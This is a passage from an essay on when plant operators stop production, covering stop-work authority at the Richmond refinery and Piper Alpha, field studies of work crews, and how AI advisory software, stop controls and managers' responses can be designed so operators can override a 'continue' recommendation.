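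The questions were about unsafe work in general, so the answers probably understate the reluctance to shut down a unit. The CSB found that people at Richmond had used the authority successfully when a colleague skipped a step in a procedure, wore the wrong protective equipment or worked at height without proper precautions, but that they found it much harder to use for leaks, vibration and process upsets, especially when a shutdown was under discussion. In April 2010, operators raised serious concerns about a leak of hot jet fuel in another unit. The unit kept running for two days, until the leak became much worse.

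People often fail to intervene even over small matters. In a 2010 study cited by the CSB, the consultancy RAD Group found that 2,600 workers, mostly in oil and gas services, intervened directly in only 39% of the unsafe acts they saw. The main reasons for not intervening were that they expected the other person to become angry or defensive and did not believe they could stop the behaviour. The second reason does not apply to a console operator, who can be sure that the shutdown button will work, but shutting down a unit may anger far more people.

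The CSB concluded that a company should not rely on stop-work authority as a safeguard, because it leaves one person to oppose a group during an emergency. The CSB recommended deciding beforehand which conditions require a shutdown. Chevron has since adopted a leak protocol that specifies these conditions and requires the group to meet at a safe distance and go through a checklist, which includes the temperature and the pipe's corrosion history. The CSB says the protocol would require a shutdown for a leak like the one in 2012.

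Under this approach, the operator judges whether the leak meets the criteria rather than whether the danger is great enough. An operator who stops because the protocol requires it has less to explain afterwards. Similarly, California's rule allows employees near a leak only after the refinery has isolated it, shut down and depressurised the process, or set conditions for handling the leak that are at least as safe. Nobody could isolate the pipe at Richmond, so under this rule the managers would have needed a good reason to believe that stripping insulation from a pipe full of hot oil was as safe as shutting down.

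### Piper Alpha's neighbours

Operators may be even more reluctant to stop when the danger is somewhere else. On July 6, 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea, killing 167 people. Two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan, sent their oil to shore through the same pipeline. Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, found that both kept producing after the first explosion, Claymore for about an hour. This kept the shared pipeline under pressure, and oil flowing back from it fed the fire on Piper.

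Here too, people made the decision to continue. Cullen found the managers of the two platforms poorly prepared for an emergency on a platform connected to their own. Stopping earlier would have removed some of the fuel but would not have put out the fire, because the gas pipelines connected to Piper also burst, and they held far too much gas to empty in time.

Most stop-work texts apply when a person's own work is dangerous, and nothing was wrong with the work on Claymore. An advisory system connected only to Claymore's instruments would probably have recommended continuing. The US offshore rule requires one person to have ultimate authority over facilities that are attached, or that are close together and working on the same operation. It may well not cover platforms miles apart that share only a pipeline.

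### Crews that stopped often

Accident reports focus on the occasions when nobody stopped. For *"We can stop work, but then nothing gets done"*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) held ten focus groups in the liquefied-gas industry to find out more generally what helps and hinders people in stopping work. According to the summary in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021), people found it harder to stop when they feared others' reactions, disagreed with them about the risk or doubted that anyone would take them seriously. Experience and job security also made a difference. Support from managers and colleagues helped, and so did written procedures and stop-work policies, because workers could give them as the reason for stopping.

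Focus groups rely on what people remember and are willing to discuss, so Havinga and colleagues observed crews at work. During a three-month study at a water utility, the lead researcher rode along with six crews, ten operators in all, as they repaired leaks and burst pipes. The researchers counted a decision about stopping whenever a crew left a job unfinished or considered doing so. This definition is much broader than a safety stop, which partly explains why they found so many.

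Single-person crews handed over all or part of almost half their jobs. Crews stopped at least one job on more than half of the days observed. They stopped when another crew had better equipment or more people, when the job would outlast the shift, or when it would cut off many customers' water around dinner time. They saw this as finding the best way to get the job done rather than as a safety decision. Dispatchers expected many jobs to come back, and nobody asked for a justification.

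Procedures, by contrast, seldom led crews to stop. The crews had to complete checklists for hazardous activities and for their vehicles, and were supposed to cancel the work if they could not meet a requirement. Five of the six crews said at least one item on that day's activity checklists was impossible. Some ticked it anyway and others left it blank or put a cross, but they all did the work in much the same way. One operator said a two-person crew would need two hours to do all its vehicle checks thoroughly.

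The researcher saw only one stop that matched a checklist requirement. The operator called off a job without opening the checklist after finding that it was inside a railway corridor, where the crew needed a rail observer. Havinga and colleagues explain that the next crew could do this job more safely with an observer, whereas stopping over an impossible checklist item would leave the next crew with the same problem.

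This helps reconcile the study with the CSB's preference for fixed criteria. A rule that requires a stop seems to work when stopping lets workers do the job more safely. A leak protocol meets that condition because a crew can repair a cold, empty pipe far more safely than a hot, full one.

### The case against authority policies

Havinga and colleagues argue that if stopping is an ordinary part of the job, workers are unlikely to need a policy that permits it or training that encourages it. They recommend giving crews other ways to complete the work, such as a specialised team that can take over. They also note that assertiveness training has made people more willing to challenge superiors in exercises, but that the broader programmes that include it have not been shown to improve safety.

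Their study supports the recommendation better than it supports the argument against policies. They observed one organisation and did not compare it with a similar one that had no policy. Crews said that people took them seriously when they stopped and that nobody had punished operators who stopped because of fatigue. A credible policy aims to create those conditions, and where they already exist, a policy may well seem unnecessary. Weber and colleagues' focus groups, however, found policies useful. Andrew Rae worked on both studies, so the disagreement is not between opposing groups of researchers.

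A more serious objection is that a company can use the policy to blame workers. Havinga and colleagues write that such policies often create an obligation to stop, which makes it possible to hold workers responsible after an accident. They cite only a newspaper article about a fallen crane, but the CSB's investigations include a better example. In 1999 a fire killed four workers and critically injured another while they were replacing a pipe at the Tosco Avon refinery in California. Tosco's management said the workers had the authority to stop unsafe work and should have used it. The CSB answered that careful planning would have been a better safeguard. Stopping a job already under way can mean defying a supervisor's direct instructions while contractors and equipment stand idle at the company's expense.

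The United Steelworkers warn negotiators to avoid the word "obligation" for this reason, and want agreements to forbid blaming workers who did not stop. Yet the US offshore rule gives all personnel the "responsibility" as well as the authority to stop, and Chevron's policy used the same word. Such a duty is also a weak incentive to stop, because workers are much less likely to be blamed for an accident than for a needless stop.

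A duty to stop can still help an operator who wants to stop, because "I have to" is easier to tell an angry colleague than "I think we should". A company can keep that advantage by listing specific conditions that require a shutdown, such as a leak of hot oil that nobody can isolate, and giving operators the right, but not the duty, to stop in any other situation. The company then has less excuse for blaming an operator who misjudged a situation that the list did not cover.

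### From water crews to control rooms

The water crews could stop easily because a dispatcher could send someone else, and a small leak could usually wait a day. When no replacement was available and the job was urgent, the crews carried on. They were also reluctant to leave an open hole in the road or a customer without water. Crews at the most remote depot, who heard more about what happened to cancelled jobs, mentioned the consequences of stopping most often.

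A console operator is nearly always in the same position as the crew with no replacement, because no second plant can take over the work and the next shift has to work with the same pipe. A shutdown also costs far more than a cancelled repair and is far more conspicuous. The Richmond surveys are therefore better evidence about control rooms than the water study, even though they recorded only what people said they would do.

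The closest equivalent to handing over a job is one of the milder stops, such as putting a unit on recirculation while someone checks a leak. The operator can describe this as protecting the unit, and production can resume within hours if the leak is harmless. If operators did this as routinely as the water crews return jobs to the dispatcher, a single hold would attract little attention. The advisory system could also recommend a hold, rather than only continuing or shutting down.

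People may also keep a plant running when it should stop because they are looking for a better way to do the job. The group at Richmond was doing this when it considered a clamp, built a scaffold and reduced the feed rate. The lower rate looked sensible, but it left the pipe hot and full of oil. A milder measure can replace a shutdown only if it removes the danger or gives people time to investigate from a safe distance.

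## Designing the advice and the stop control

To stop production against an automated system's advice, an operator has to read the recommendation, doubt it and press the stop control, and designers can make each step easier or harder. Support for their design choices comes mostly from engineering standards, a theoretical model and experiments on other tasks, and researchers have tested hardly any of them in control rooms.

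### What the recommendation should show

If the system only says "continue", the operator has nothing to weigh against a radio call about dripping oil. A more useful recommendation includes the conditions it depends on, what the software has no data about, and the point at which the advice would change. In the running example, the screen could show a 0.1% chance of an accident and note that the recommendation would change at 0.5%. The operator would then know that stopping is justified if the leak makes an accident at least about five times as likely.

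The list of missing data helps guard against automation bias. At Richmond, a line on a screen reading "no thickness reading for this section" would at least have shown the gap in the inspectors' data. The list has to be specific, though. A standing notice that sensors may miss small leaks is true on every shift, so operators will soon stop reading it.

Showing operators the point at which the advice would change can also mislead them. If the screen shows that the recommendation will change at a certain pressure, an operator may wait for that pressure while a leak that the gauge will never register grows. The screen should therefore show the list of missing data beside that pressure value.

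Standards and guidance support this kind of display in general terms. *Automation*, a chapter of the 2003 design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, says users should be able to visualise the consequences of a decision, whether they or the automation made it. In December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with the NSA and others. It tells companies to learn the states in which an AI system can fail and its ratio of false to true alarms.

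That comparison helps operators interpret a warning. Suppose one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, and the software flags 90% of the dangerous situations and 1% of the safe ones. In 100,000 situations, it would flag 90 dangerous ones and 999 safe ones, so only about 8% of its warnings would be correct. Operators who know only that figure will probably ignore the next warning. Showing them the 0.5% threshold as well gives them good reason to stop, because 8% is far above it.

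CISA and ASD's ACSC consider it an open question whether tools that explain an AI model's reasoning are good enough for industrial plants. Until that question is settled, designers would do better to display plain facts, such as inspection dates and which detectors are out of service, than these explanations.

The system could also present several options instead of a single recommendation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, a tool used in the control room of an electricity transmission company. GridOptions gives evidence for and against several possible actions, whereas most tools offer one that the operator can only accept or reject. A refinery version might list continuing, recirculation and a controlled shutdown. An operator who chose to stop would not be visibly rejecting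 a recommendation, which should reduce the deviation penalty. The paper says the approach mitigates both over-reliance and under-reliance, but it reports no figures, and several options take longer to read than one.

### Giving no recommendation

The software can show "don't know" instead of a recommendation when the risk is neither clearly low nor clearly high. McLaughlin and Spiess add this option to their model and find two benefits. The operator learns that the risk is in this middle range, and the deviation penalty disappears because there is no advice to go against. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, with this option, a designer can always find a rule for giving advice that does at least as well, on average, as the better of the human alone and the machine alone. This guarantee does not hold when the advice must always be "continue" or "stop".

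The proof assumes that nobody is penalized for acting when the software has no recommendation. This assumption is doubtful in a plant, which keeps running by default. Operators may also take a blank space on the screen as an all-clear. The display should therefore state that the software has no recommendation and that the decision is the operator's.

Withholding advice does more harm when the software would otherwise show a probability, because the operator loses that information. Adding a "don't know" option to simple yes-or-no advice, by contrast, gives the operator extra information. In the model, hiding a probability can help only if the advice was distorting decisions.

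The running example can show both effects. Suppose the software stays silent whenever its estimate is between 0.05% and 5%, and the average risk in those cases is 0.3%. Its estimate of 0.1% falls in that range, so the operator doesn't see it and has to start from 0.3%. The operator might then notice a faint sign of trouble that doubles the odds of an accident, or hear about the oil leak, which multiplies the odds by twenty. As before, stopping against a recommendation to continue carries a penalty equivalent to $18 million, while stopping without a recommendation carries none.

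| | Faint sign | Oil leak |
|---|---|---|
| Risk, starting from the software's 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Risk, starting from 0.3% | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| Better choice for the plant | Continue | Stop |
| Operator's choice when advised to continue | Continue | Continue |
| Operator's choice without a recommendation | Stop | Stop |
| Effect of silence on the plant's expected loss | $1.2 million higher | $6.0 million lower |

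In this example, the plant is better off withholding the estimate as long as there are fewer than about five faint signs for every leak. If faint signs are much more common than that, it is better off showing the estimate and reducing the penalty in some other way.

McLaughlin and Spiess also find that software should less often give the recommendation people are most afraid to defy. They are mainly concerned with judges and doctors who are afraid to take a risk against cautious advice, so they suggest recommending the cautious option less. In a plant where operators are afraid to stop production, the software should instead recommend continuing less often. It should do so only when the estimated risk is some way below the threshold, and otherwise give no recommendation or suggest a hold. McLaughlin and Spiess prove their result only for small penalties and under several simplifying assumptions,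 so it supports having this margin but doesn't determine its size.

An experiment suggests that silence could have an awkward side effect. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 online participants make eight personal finance decisions. For one group, the AI gave no advice on two of the middle decisions, chosen at random. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's answer:

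| | AI always advised | AI sometimes silent |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their own financial skill in the top 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among everyone else could easily be due to chance, but the difference between them and the self-rated experts was statistically significant. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute it to the self-rated experts finding it tiring to keep reconciling advice with their own views. Experienced operators probably resemble these experts. Accepting more of the AI's advice did no harm in the study because the advice was always sound, but control room operators who occasionally saw "no recommendation" might more readily believe a wrong "continue". However, the study had only 115 self-rated experts. In place of the two silences, the comparison group was also told to pick an alternative that was no better than the best answer,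 which may have put some of them off the AI.

Withholding uncertain advice also leaves the operator without help in the hardest cases. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes this as a two-track process in which people get help with high-confidence predictions and none with the rest. An operator who has relied on the software for months may be poorly prepared when its advice suddenly stops. Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite a design for electricity grids that alerts operators in advance when the AI's confidence in its next action is low, which gives them time to catch up on the situation.

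### Asking for the operator's view first

The software could have operators enter their own risk estimate before it shows its estimate and recommendation. If an operator has already entered a 2% chance of a leak, a recommendation to continue can't have unknowingly influenced that number.

There is little evidence that asking operators for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice helps. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyses 206 trials in which 27 people answered first and the AI then disagreed. They adopted its answer 81.8% of the time when they had been least confident and 35.9% when they had been most confident. But the analysis doesn't compare them with people who saw the AI's answer first, who might have been just as willing to disagree with it. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined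 with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. That result is encouraging, but reflecting on advice is different from answering before seeing it.

Asking also takes time. The FAA warns against interrupting people during periods of high workload or at critical moments, so the question is better suited to slower decisions, such as whether to keep running overnight with a suspect pump. A log entry of "2%, continued" would look terrible after an accident, so operators who don't trust whoever reads the log will learn to enter a low number.

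### The stop control

The stop control has to work when the advisory system is wrong, frozen or switched off. Havtil allows an emergency shutdown (ESD) system on an offshore facility to connect to other systems only if faults in those systems cannot harm it. For onshore plants, it requires the means of manual activation to be physically different from the programmable parts.

*Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* (2008), a draft guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recommends connecting the manual controls after the outputs of the digital safety system, so that a software fault can't block the manual signal. Manual and automatic shutdown should preferably share only the final equipment, such as valves and pumps, and the devices that operate it. The original 1973 guide already called for accessible switches and little shared equipment. The NRC issued the revised guide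 in June 2010.

Independence from the advisory software is about the best-supported requirement for the stop control, at least for emergency shutdown. A hold is harder to make fully independent because it normally works through the plant's ordinary control system. It can still be separate from the advisory software, so that the hold button works even if the recommendation screen freezes.

The NRC draft also calls for as few operator actions as possible, with the controls in easy reach and the necessary displays visible from the same spot. This saves time and avoids mistakes under stress. A hinged cover keeps someone from triggering the emergency shutdown (ESD) button by leaning on it, and adds only about a second to a deliberate press. A hold is much easier to reverse, so its control needs no cover.

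The operator should be able to stop production without anyone's approval and without typing a reason until the plant is safe. A box asking for a supervisor's name would suggest that the decision belongs to the supervisor, which the operator in the H2Tools case already believed. The case for postponing the typed reason rests more on the time it takes than on its psychological effect, because having to type a correction had only a small effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

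Stopping should also take no more work than accepting the recommendation. If accepting takes one press and stopping takes four screens, the design adds to the deviation penalty. Even when both take the same work, the plant keeps running if the operator does nothing. A company could make each recommendation to continue lapse after an hour unless the operator confirmed it, but this seems worth doing only while a specific worry, such as a reported leak, remains unresolved. Operators who had to confirm a dozen times a shift would soon do it without looking.

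### What has to happen after the stop

After an operator approves a recommendation, the control system may carry out its steps over the next hour. Suppose a feed increase is scheduled for 2:30 p.m. and the operator puts the unit on hold at 2:10. Unless the hold cancels the increase, the flow will rise at 2:30 in a unit that everyone thinks is at rest. AI agents that hand work to one another could leave more of these pending tasks, in places the operator doesn't think to look. Gleb Tsipursky argues for cancelling them in the title of his Water Online opinion column, *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* (2026).

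Cancelling every task would be a mistake in a chemical plant, because some tasks protect the plant. A reactor may need a cooling pump to start ten minutes after the feed stops. The NRC draft says a protective action should run to completion once it begins, although an operator may step in where a procedure allows it, for instance after verifying that a trip was spurious. Designers should therefore label each task as production or protection when the software creates it. A stop would cancel the production tasks and leave the protective ones running, and the screen would list both. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging an AI system's decisions under an identity separate from any person's or machine's, which would also make the system's leftover tasks easier to find.

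The unit must not restart by itself when a timer runs out or a reading returns to normal, because someone may be standing under the pipe. The software should also not repeat its suggestion to restart unless something important changes, such as the hold approaching its time limit. An operator who has to refuse the same suggestion every five minutes may eventually give in, and each refusal adds another disagreement to the log. No experiment seems to have tested this restriction on repeated suggestions, but it would cost little to implement and is hard to object to.

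A plant can still be dangerous after it stops, because vessels may be under pressure and some reactions go on producing heat after the feed is cut off. Each kind of stop therefore needs a defined safe state that specifies which valves close, which pumps keep running, and how long the plant can stay in that state. CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly advise companies to define a known good state and to set the level of poor performance at which the plant goes back to running without AI. They also recommend that safety procedures cover how to switch off or replace the AI.

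The operator then has to run the plant by hand, which is difficult if the only manual control is a button that starts an automatic sequence. In a letter to Control Global, Jake Brodsky describes a large water utility that automated its filter cleaning in the mid-1980s. Operators pressed a button and the sequence ran very reliably. Within a few years, most of them had forgotten how the cleaning worked. The plant superintendent, one of three people who still knew, kept adding more elaborate versions and then retired. The controls engineer moved to another job, and the utility became afraid to upgrade the system.

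Hundreds of separate valve commands would be no more usable than the single button. The NRC draft calls for one control that starts the whole protective action, as well as individual controls for the pumps and valves that action needs. Under the FAA standard, a system must not depend so heavily on automation that people can no longer run it manually or recover from an emergency. Operators also need to practise with the controls to be able to do this. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can intervene effectively only if they understand when to act and have the means to do so. Without both, they are responsible for preventing harm but unable to prevent it.

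### More than one kind of stop

If the emergency shutdown (ESD) button is the only way to stop, an operator who sees a 2% chance of a problem must either do nothing or take the most drastic action available. The *Canada Oil and Gas Installations Regulations* (1996) require at least two levels of emergency shutdown on offshore production installations. They also require a signal at the control point that shows what caused the shutdown and which equipment it has shut down and isolated.

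Both levels in the Canadian rule are shutdowns. An operator also needs milder stops, such as a hold or recirculation, on the same panel as the ESD. These disrupt production less, so operators can use them on weaker evidence. However, an operator may pick a mild stop that leaves the hazard in place, as the reduced feed did at Richmond. Each button's label should therefore list what the stop leaves unchanged. For example, "Reduce rate" could have "line stays hot and full" printed under it, so the operator knows that the leak can still catch fire.

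### Who should have the last word

Engineers disagree about whether automation should ever be able to overrule the operator. *Operator or Automation?*, an episode of the safety podcast DisasterCast, calls this the "Question of Final Authority" and finds it in many industries. Aircraft software can stop a pilot from making a dangerous manoeuvre. Some hospital infusion pumps have dose limits that a doctor can override, while others have limits that nobody can override.

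Béla Lipták, a safety consultant who edits a standard handbook for instrument engineers, thinks automation should have the power to overrule the operator. In a reply to Brodsky's letter, he proposes an independent layer called "overrule safety control", which sets limits that neither the operator nor the autopilot can cross. He argues that the layer is safe because it is separate from both, and that if it breaks, the plant goes back to normal control. Lipták studied seven major accidents and blames five on various degrees of manual operation without such a layer, one on bad design, and one on an operator who relied too much on automation and failed to act.

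Lipták chose and classified the seven accidents himself, so they are weak evidence about accidents in general. He is also only half right about what happens when the layer breaks. If it fails to act, the plant stays under normal control, but if it acts on a false reading, it overrules an operator who may be correct. Brodsky's example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its airspeed sensors iced up and gave conflicting readings. Lipták would replace those sensors with radar and GPS, but GPS measures speed over the ground, and whether a wing stalls depends on the air flowing over it.

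Brodsky's main objection is that more automation makes plants more complex and operators less practised, so that neither can cope when an instrument fails. The FAA standard also puts the user in command, because the user is responsible for the task and automation can fail. But it allows automation to veto a user's action when the user has too little time to decide. HSE says one function of control systems is to prevent automatic or manual actions that might start a hazard, which is close to Lipták's red line.

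Both sides accept some automatic protection and disagree mostly about how much. As a rough guide to when there is time for a human decision, the NRC draft says that a plant relying on manual action alone should normally give the operator 30 minutes to analyse the problem and respond. By that standard, the 5 to 10 minutes' warning from Honeywell's software would be too short to rely on the operator alone.

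Most plants could settle much of the dispute by letting either the operator or the automatic protection stop production, and letting neither force it to continue. Operators could not override a trip under stress, as Lipták wants, and software could not reverse an operator's decision to stop, as his critics want.

Letting either the operator or the automation stop production reduces missed hazards but increases needless stops. If each independently misses 10% of hazards, together they miss only 1%. But if each also stops needlessly in 1% of safe situations, the plant stops needlessly in about 2%.

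"Automatic protection" here should mean the safety trips, which act on fixed limits that engineers can test. CISA and ASD's ACSC say large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in industrial plants, partly because they can invent data. If advisory software recommends stopping, it should alert the operator and perhaps a second person, but not be able to shut down the plant.

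The rule fails when stopping is dangerous. If a reaction is producing heat, stopping the cooling pumps could cause the explosion the operator was trying to prevent. Shutting down a power station may cut off electricity to people who depend on it. DisasterCast asks whether railway staff should be able to override signals to move a train out of danger. Presumably they should if the train is in a burning tunnel. A better rule for a plant would let either the operator or the automated system move it towards its defined safe state, and let neither prevent that. Stopping production would then leave the cooling running. A plant whose safest state is to keep operating, at least for a while, needs its own rule.

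Even this version doesn't settle which stop should take priority. An operator may be halfway through a controlled shutdown when a trip closes the valves at once and makes the upset worse. Designers can reduce such conflicts by checking that each controlled shutdown stays within the trip limits, but they can't foresee every case. Applied literally, the rule would also forbid the bypasses that some units need to start, so the company has to authorise those separately.

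### From recommendation to log entry

The sequence below applies these choices to the running example. It assumes that recirculation in this unit routes the oil around the leaking line and isolates that line, which nobody could do at Richmond.

| Time | On the screen | In the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | "Continue; raise feed at 2:30. Chance of accident before 4:00: 0.1%. Advice changes at 0.5%. No data on pipe wall between inspection points." | The operator accepts, and the control system queues the feed increase. |
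| 2:10 | No change | A field operator radios that oil is dripping from an insulated pipe, and moves away from it. |
| 2:11 | Equal buttons for "Continue", "Hold" and "Shut down". Under "Hold": "Isolates line 4. Unit stays hot." | The operator presses "Hold" once. |
| 2:12 | "Holding. Safe until 6:00. Cancelled: feed increase. Still running: cooling water. Restart by operator only." | Valves close on both sides of the leaking line. |
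| 2:25 | "Reason for hold?" with a short list and a space for comments | The operator picks "Leak reported from field" and adds the location. |

The emergency shutdown (ESD) button is on its own panel and stays within reach throughout. The software does not prompt the operator for an estimate at 2:10, because answering would delay the hold. If the hold fails to isolate the line, the screen shows this immediately and the operator can go straight to a shutdown.

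The software fills in most of the log entry, and the operator supplies only the reason:

*2:11 p.m. Operator put unit on hold. Reason: leak reported from field, line 4. Software estimate at the time: 0.1%, without pipe-wall data. Hold cancelled feed increase set for 2:30.*

The entry records the software's recommendation and the information it lacked, so a manager who reads it the next morning can see why the operator disagreed. It also calls the stop a "hold", because with a term like "deviation from recommendation" the operator would seem to have something to explain before anyone had looked at the pipe.

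## What managers do before and after a stop

A manager will see the log entry for the 2:11 p.m. hold the next morning. If the manager asks where the oil was dripping from, the operator will probably act just as quickly on the next leak. Asking why the unit missed its target could make the operator, and everyone who hears about it, hesitate next time. Managers can also make stopping easier by agreeing with the crew in advance on what would call for a stop.

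### Limits set in advance

For *Operational Decision-making in High-hazard Organizations*, the safety researcher Jan Hayes collected stories from the people who run shifts at a chemical plant, a nuclear power station and an air traffic control organisation. Hayes found that all three organisations depended heavily on these people's judgement. An oil refinery executive had once told Hayes that there was nothing to study in how operational staff make safety decisions, because the procedures covered it all.

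*At the Nuclear Power Station*, a chapter of the book, describes how shift managers dealt with a developing fault. They followed the station's operating instructions and then set a limit for that particular situation at which they would stop, which they called a line in the sand. This was a strong norm among them. At the chemical plant, shift managers relied much less on written rules, and some problems led them to shut down part or all of the plant immediately.

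The limits depended on the state of the plant's safety barriers, such as alarms, trips and relief valves. Hayes (2012) reports in *Use of safety barriers in operational safety decision making* that managers looked at which barriers still worked rather than calculating the risk from first principles. For example, a manager might decide to keep the plant running with one cooling pump out of service but to shut it down if the standby pump develops a fault.

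Counting barriers is a rough way of estimating p, the chance of an accident. Suppose a particular fault has a 20% chance of occurring during a shift. The operator fails to respond correctly to the alarm one time in ten, and the safety trip fails one time in a hundred.

| Barriers working | Chance of an accident during the shift | Compared with the 0.5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm and trip | 20% × 1/10 × 1/100 = 0.02% | Continue |
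| Trip only | 20% × 1/100 = 0.2% | Continue |
| Alarm only | 20% × 1/10 = 2% | Stop |

On these figures, the shift manager can keep running without the alarm but should stop if the trip is out of service. The multiplication assumes that the barriers fail independently, so the true risk is much higher if one power failure could disable both.

Advisory software can easily miss a trip that doesn't work. A trip has no effect on the process until it acts, so a forecast of temperatures and pressures looks the same whether the trip works or not. Unless someone has configured the software to check the trip, it could keep recommending "continue" after the plant has lost its most important protection.

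A limit set early should also be easier to keep under pressure. When a fault first appears, the shift manager can think about what real danger would look like before the crew has spent hours on a repair and a customer is on the phone. Later, each hour may look only slightly worse than the last. If p starts at 0.2% and grows by a tenth every hour, it passes the 0.5% threshold in the tenth hour, but nothing special happens in that hour to prompt a stop. A manager who wrote down at the start what they would stop for has a reason to act.

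A limit that the site manager agreed to in advance also changes who has to justify themselves. An operator who stops at the limit is following the plan, even if the software recommends continuing, and anyone who wants to keep running has to argue for changing the plan. This should reduce the deviation penalty, although nobody seems to have measured by how much.

People can still talk themselves into moving the limit. A sensible rule is to move it only because of new information about the hazard or the barriers, not because a delivery is late, and to record that information. The crew also needs to know that they are allowed to stop before reaching the limit, or they may treat it as permission to keep running until they get there.

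Hayes suggests turning the practice into a procedure, similar to the permits that plants already require for hazardous jobs, so that others could audit the decisions. That would help a new shift manager who has not picked up the norm from colleagues. But people who have to fill in a form every day can start ticking boxes without doing the checks, as the water crews did when they ticked impossible checklist items.

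The Energy Institute describes a shift manager, also from Hayes's research, who twice shut down an entire plant rather than run part of it on intermediate storage. An advisory system designed to avoid downtime would presumably have recommended using the storage. According to the Energy Institute, managers who make such decisions see applying judgement as their job and do not simply follow formal rules.

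### Why operators hesitate

The Energy Institute's briefing on willingness to act reports that workers on an offshore platform jokingly called the emergency shutdown button the "P45 button", after the form that British employers give people who leave a job.

The briefing gives several reasons besides fear for one's job why operators hesitate to shut down. An operator may have seen a colleague reprimanded or ridiculed for a cautious decision that turned out to be wrong. They may want to avoid the extra work that follows a shutdown, feel unable to challenge someone more senior, or copy a group that is ignoring the problem. Some can't tell whether a vapour is steam or smoke, and others don't want to believe the worst.

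The 2016 briefing also describes a kind of complacency in which people assume that an automated system, or somebody else, has already detected the problem and will deal with it. The current advisory products, which came well after the briefing, give operators more reason to make that assumption.

These causes need different remedies. Better training in recognising leaks can help an operator who can't tell steam from smoke, but one who expects to be fired needs a promise of protection. Managers therefore have to find out why their own operators hesitate. The briefing lists twelve questions to start with, including whether operators would discourage each other from starting an ESD and whether unwritten rules about shutdowns contradict the official ones.

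The Energy Institute wants managers to tell everyone on site, through inductions, daily briefings and signs, that they may shut down if in doubt. It also wants managers to give examples of situations that need action and to explain what to do when the warning signs are unclear. It says waiting and consulting others may be acceptable in some cases. A company that follows this advice should specify those cases. Otherwise, a manager can always complain afterwards that the operator should have asked first. One reasonable rule would be to consult only after putting the unit on hold, or when the danger cannot grow during the conversation.

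Another question in the briefing is whether training includes drills. In a plant with advisory software, at least some drills should have the software recommend continuing while a field operator reports something that no instrument can measure. Operators would then practise disagreeing with the software as well as pressing the stop button. In a few drills, the stop should turn out to have been unnecessary, because supervisors need to practise responding to that.

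Mixed messages are harder to remove than gaps in training. A supervisor may promise to support any shutdown and then show by tone or body language that they would prefer none. Even the briefing contains mixed messages. According to its introduction, management encourages an ESD when there is a danger to life or to the whole plant, but frequent use could cause operational problems, safety issues and lost revenue. All of this is true, but an operator may remember mainly the warning.

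### Second-guessing and praise

Operators can learn to hesitate even where nobody has ever been punished. In the H2Tools case, the training materials had made clear that the operator had written authority to shut down. CCPS (2018), the account of the case by AIChE's Center for Chemical Process Safety, explains why the operator did not use that authority.

A runaway reaction, which produces heat faster than the equipment can remove it, was rapidly raising the pressure and temperature. The operator did not stop the process. Flammable material escaped and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, injuring people and damaging the plant. When asked why they had not felt comfortable making the decision themselves, the operator said that over the years investigators had second-guessed people who used their authority to stop.

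The old investigation reports described how operators could have controlled the upset while keeping the process running. Some suggested disciplinary action, although managers never took any.

A clean disciplinary record gives operators less reassurance than it seems to. In the running example, a penalty equivalent to losing about $620 of their own money is enough to make an operator continue at a 2% risk. If losing their job would cost them $62,000, a 1% chance of dismissal has the same effect. To be 95% confident from the record alone that the chance is below 1%, they would need to see about 300 stops without a dismissal, and few plants have had that many. Operators have other reasons to trust their managers, but a report that proposes discipline is evidence against trusting them, whatever the managers then decide.

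The investigators may well have been right about the alternatives. CCPS accepts that operators who shut down could sometimes have regained control without stopping. It argues that operators have the authority to stop because a person under that much pressure can hardly know whether such an option exists.

The Energy Institute gives a more positive example from an offshore facility. Two operators inspecting pipework noticed a leaking valve and found condensation around a plug on a pressure gauge assembly. They halted the start-up of a high-pressure compressor and isolated the system for repair. Start-up was 12 hours late, but the vice president in charge of the business unit praised the crew and visibly supported them.

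The stop was easy to praise because anyone could see the leak. If managers praise only the stops that turn out to be justified, operators will notice that the others get no praise. A better test is how managers treat a costly stop that proves unnecessary, and Hayes describes one at the nuclear station.

Engineers found an unexpected weld failure in one of the two reactors while it was shut for maintenance. A shift manager who came on duty later asked the technical specialists whether the running reactor could have the same fault, and what the worst credible damage would be if it did. They could not rule out the fault or a significant release of gas, although radiation containment was not at risk. No procedure covered the situation, and the shift manager shut down the running reactor.

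The reactor did have a similar fault, but engineering analysis showed that no gas could have leaked. The station had lost a week of the reactor's output. Financially, at least, the shift manager told Hayes, "I took the reactor off for no good reason". But the site manager openly congratulated them on making the right decision.

Hayes chose to study organisations where things usually go right, so the story does not show how common such a response is. It does show that a site manager can judge a decision separately from its result when a week's production is at stake. Neither case involved software recommending the opposite, which would have made the congratulations a little harder to give.

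### The outcome nobody sees

The nuclear station was lucky that its engineers could work out what would have happened. After many stops, the evidence disappears as the pipe cools and the pressure falls, so the manager reviewing the stop sees only what it cost. Even if investigators could always work out what would have happened, they would find that continuing would have been safe in about 98 of every 100 stops made at a 2% risk, like the one in the running example.

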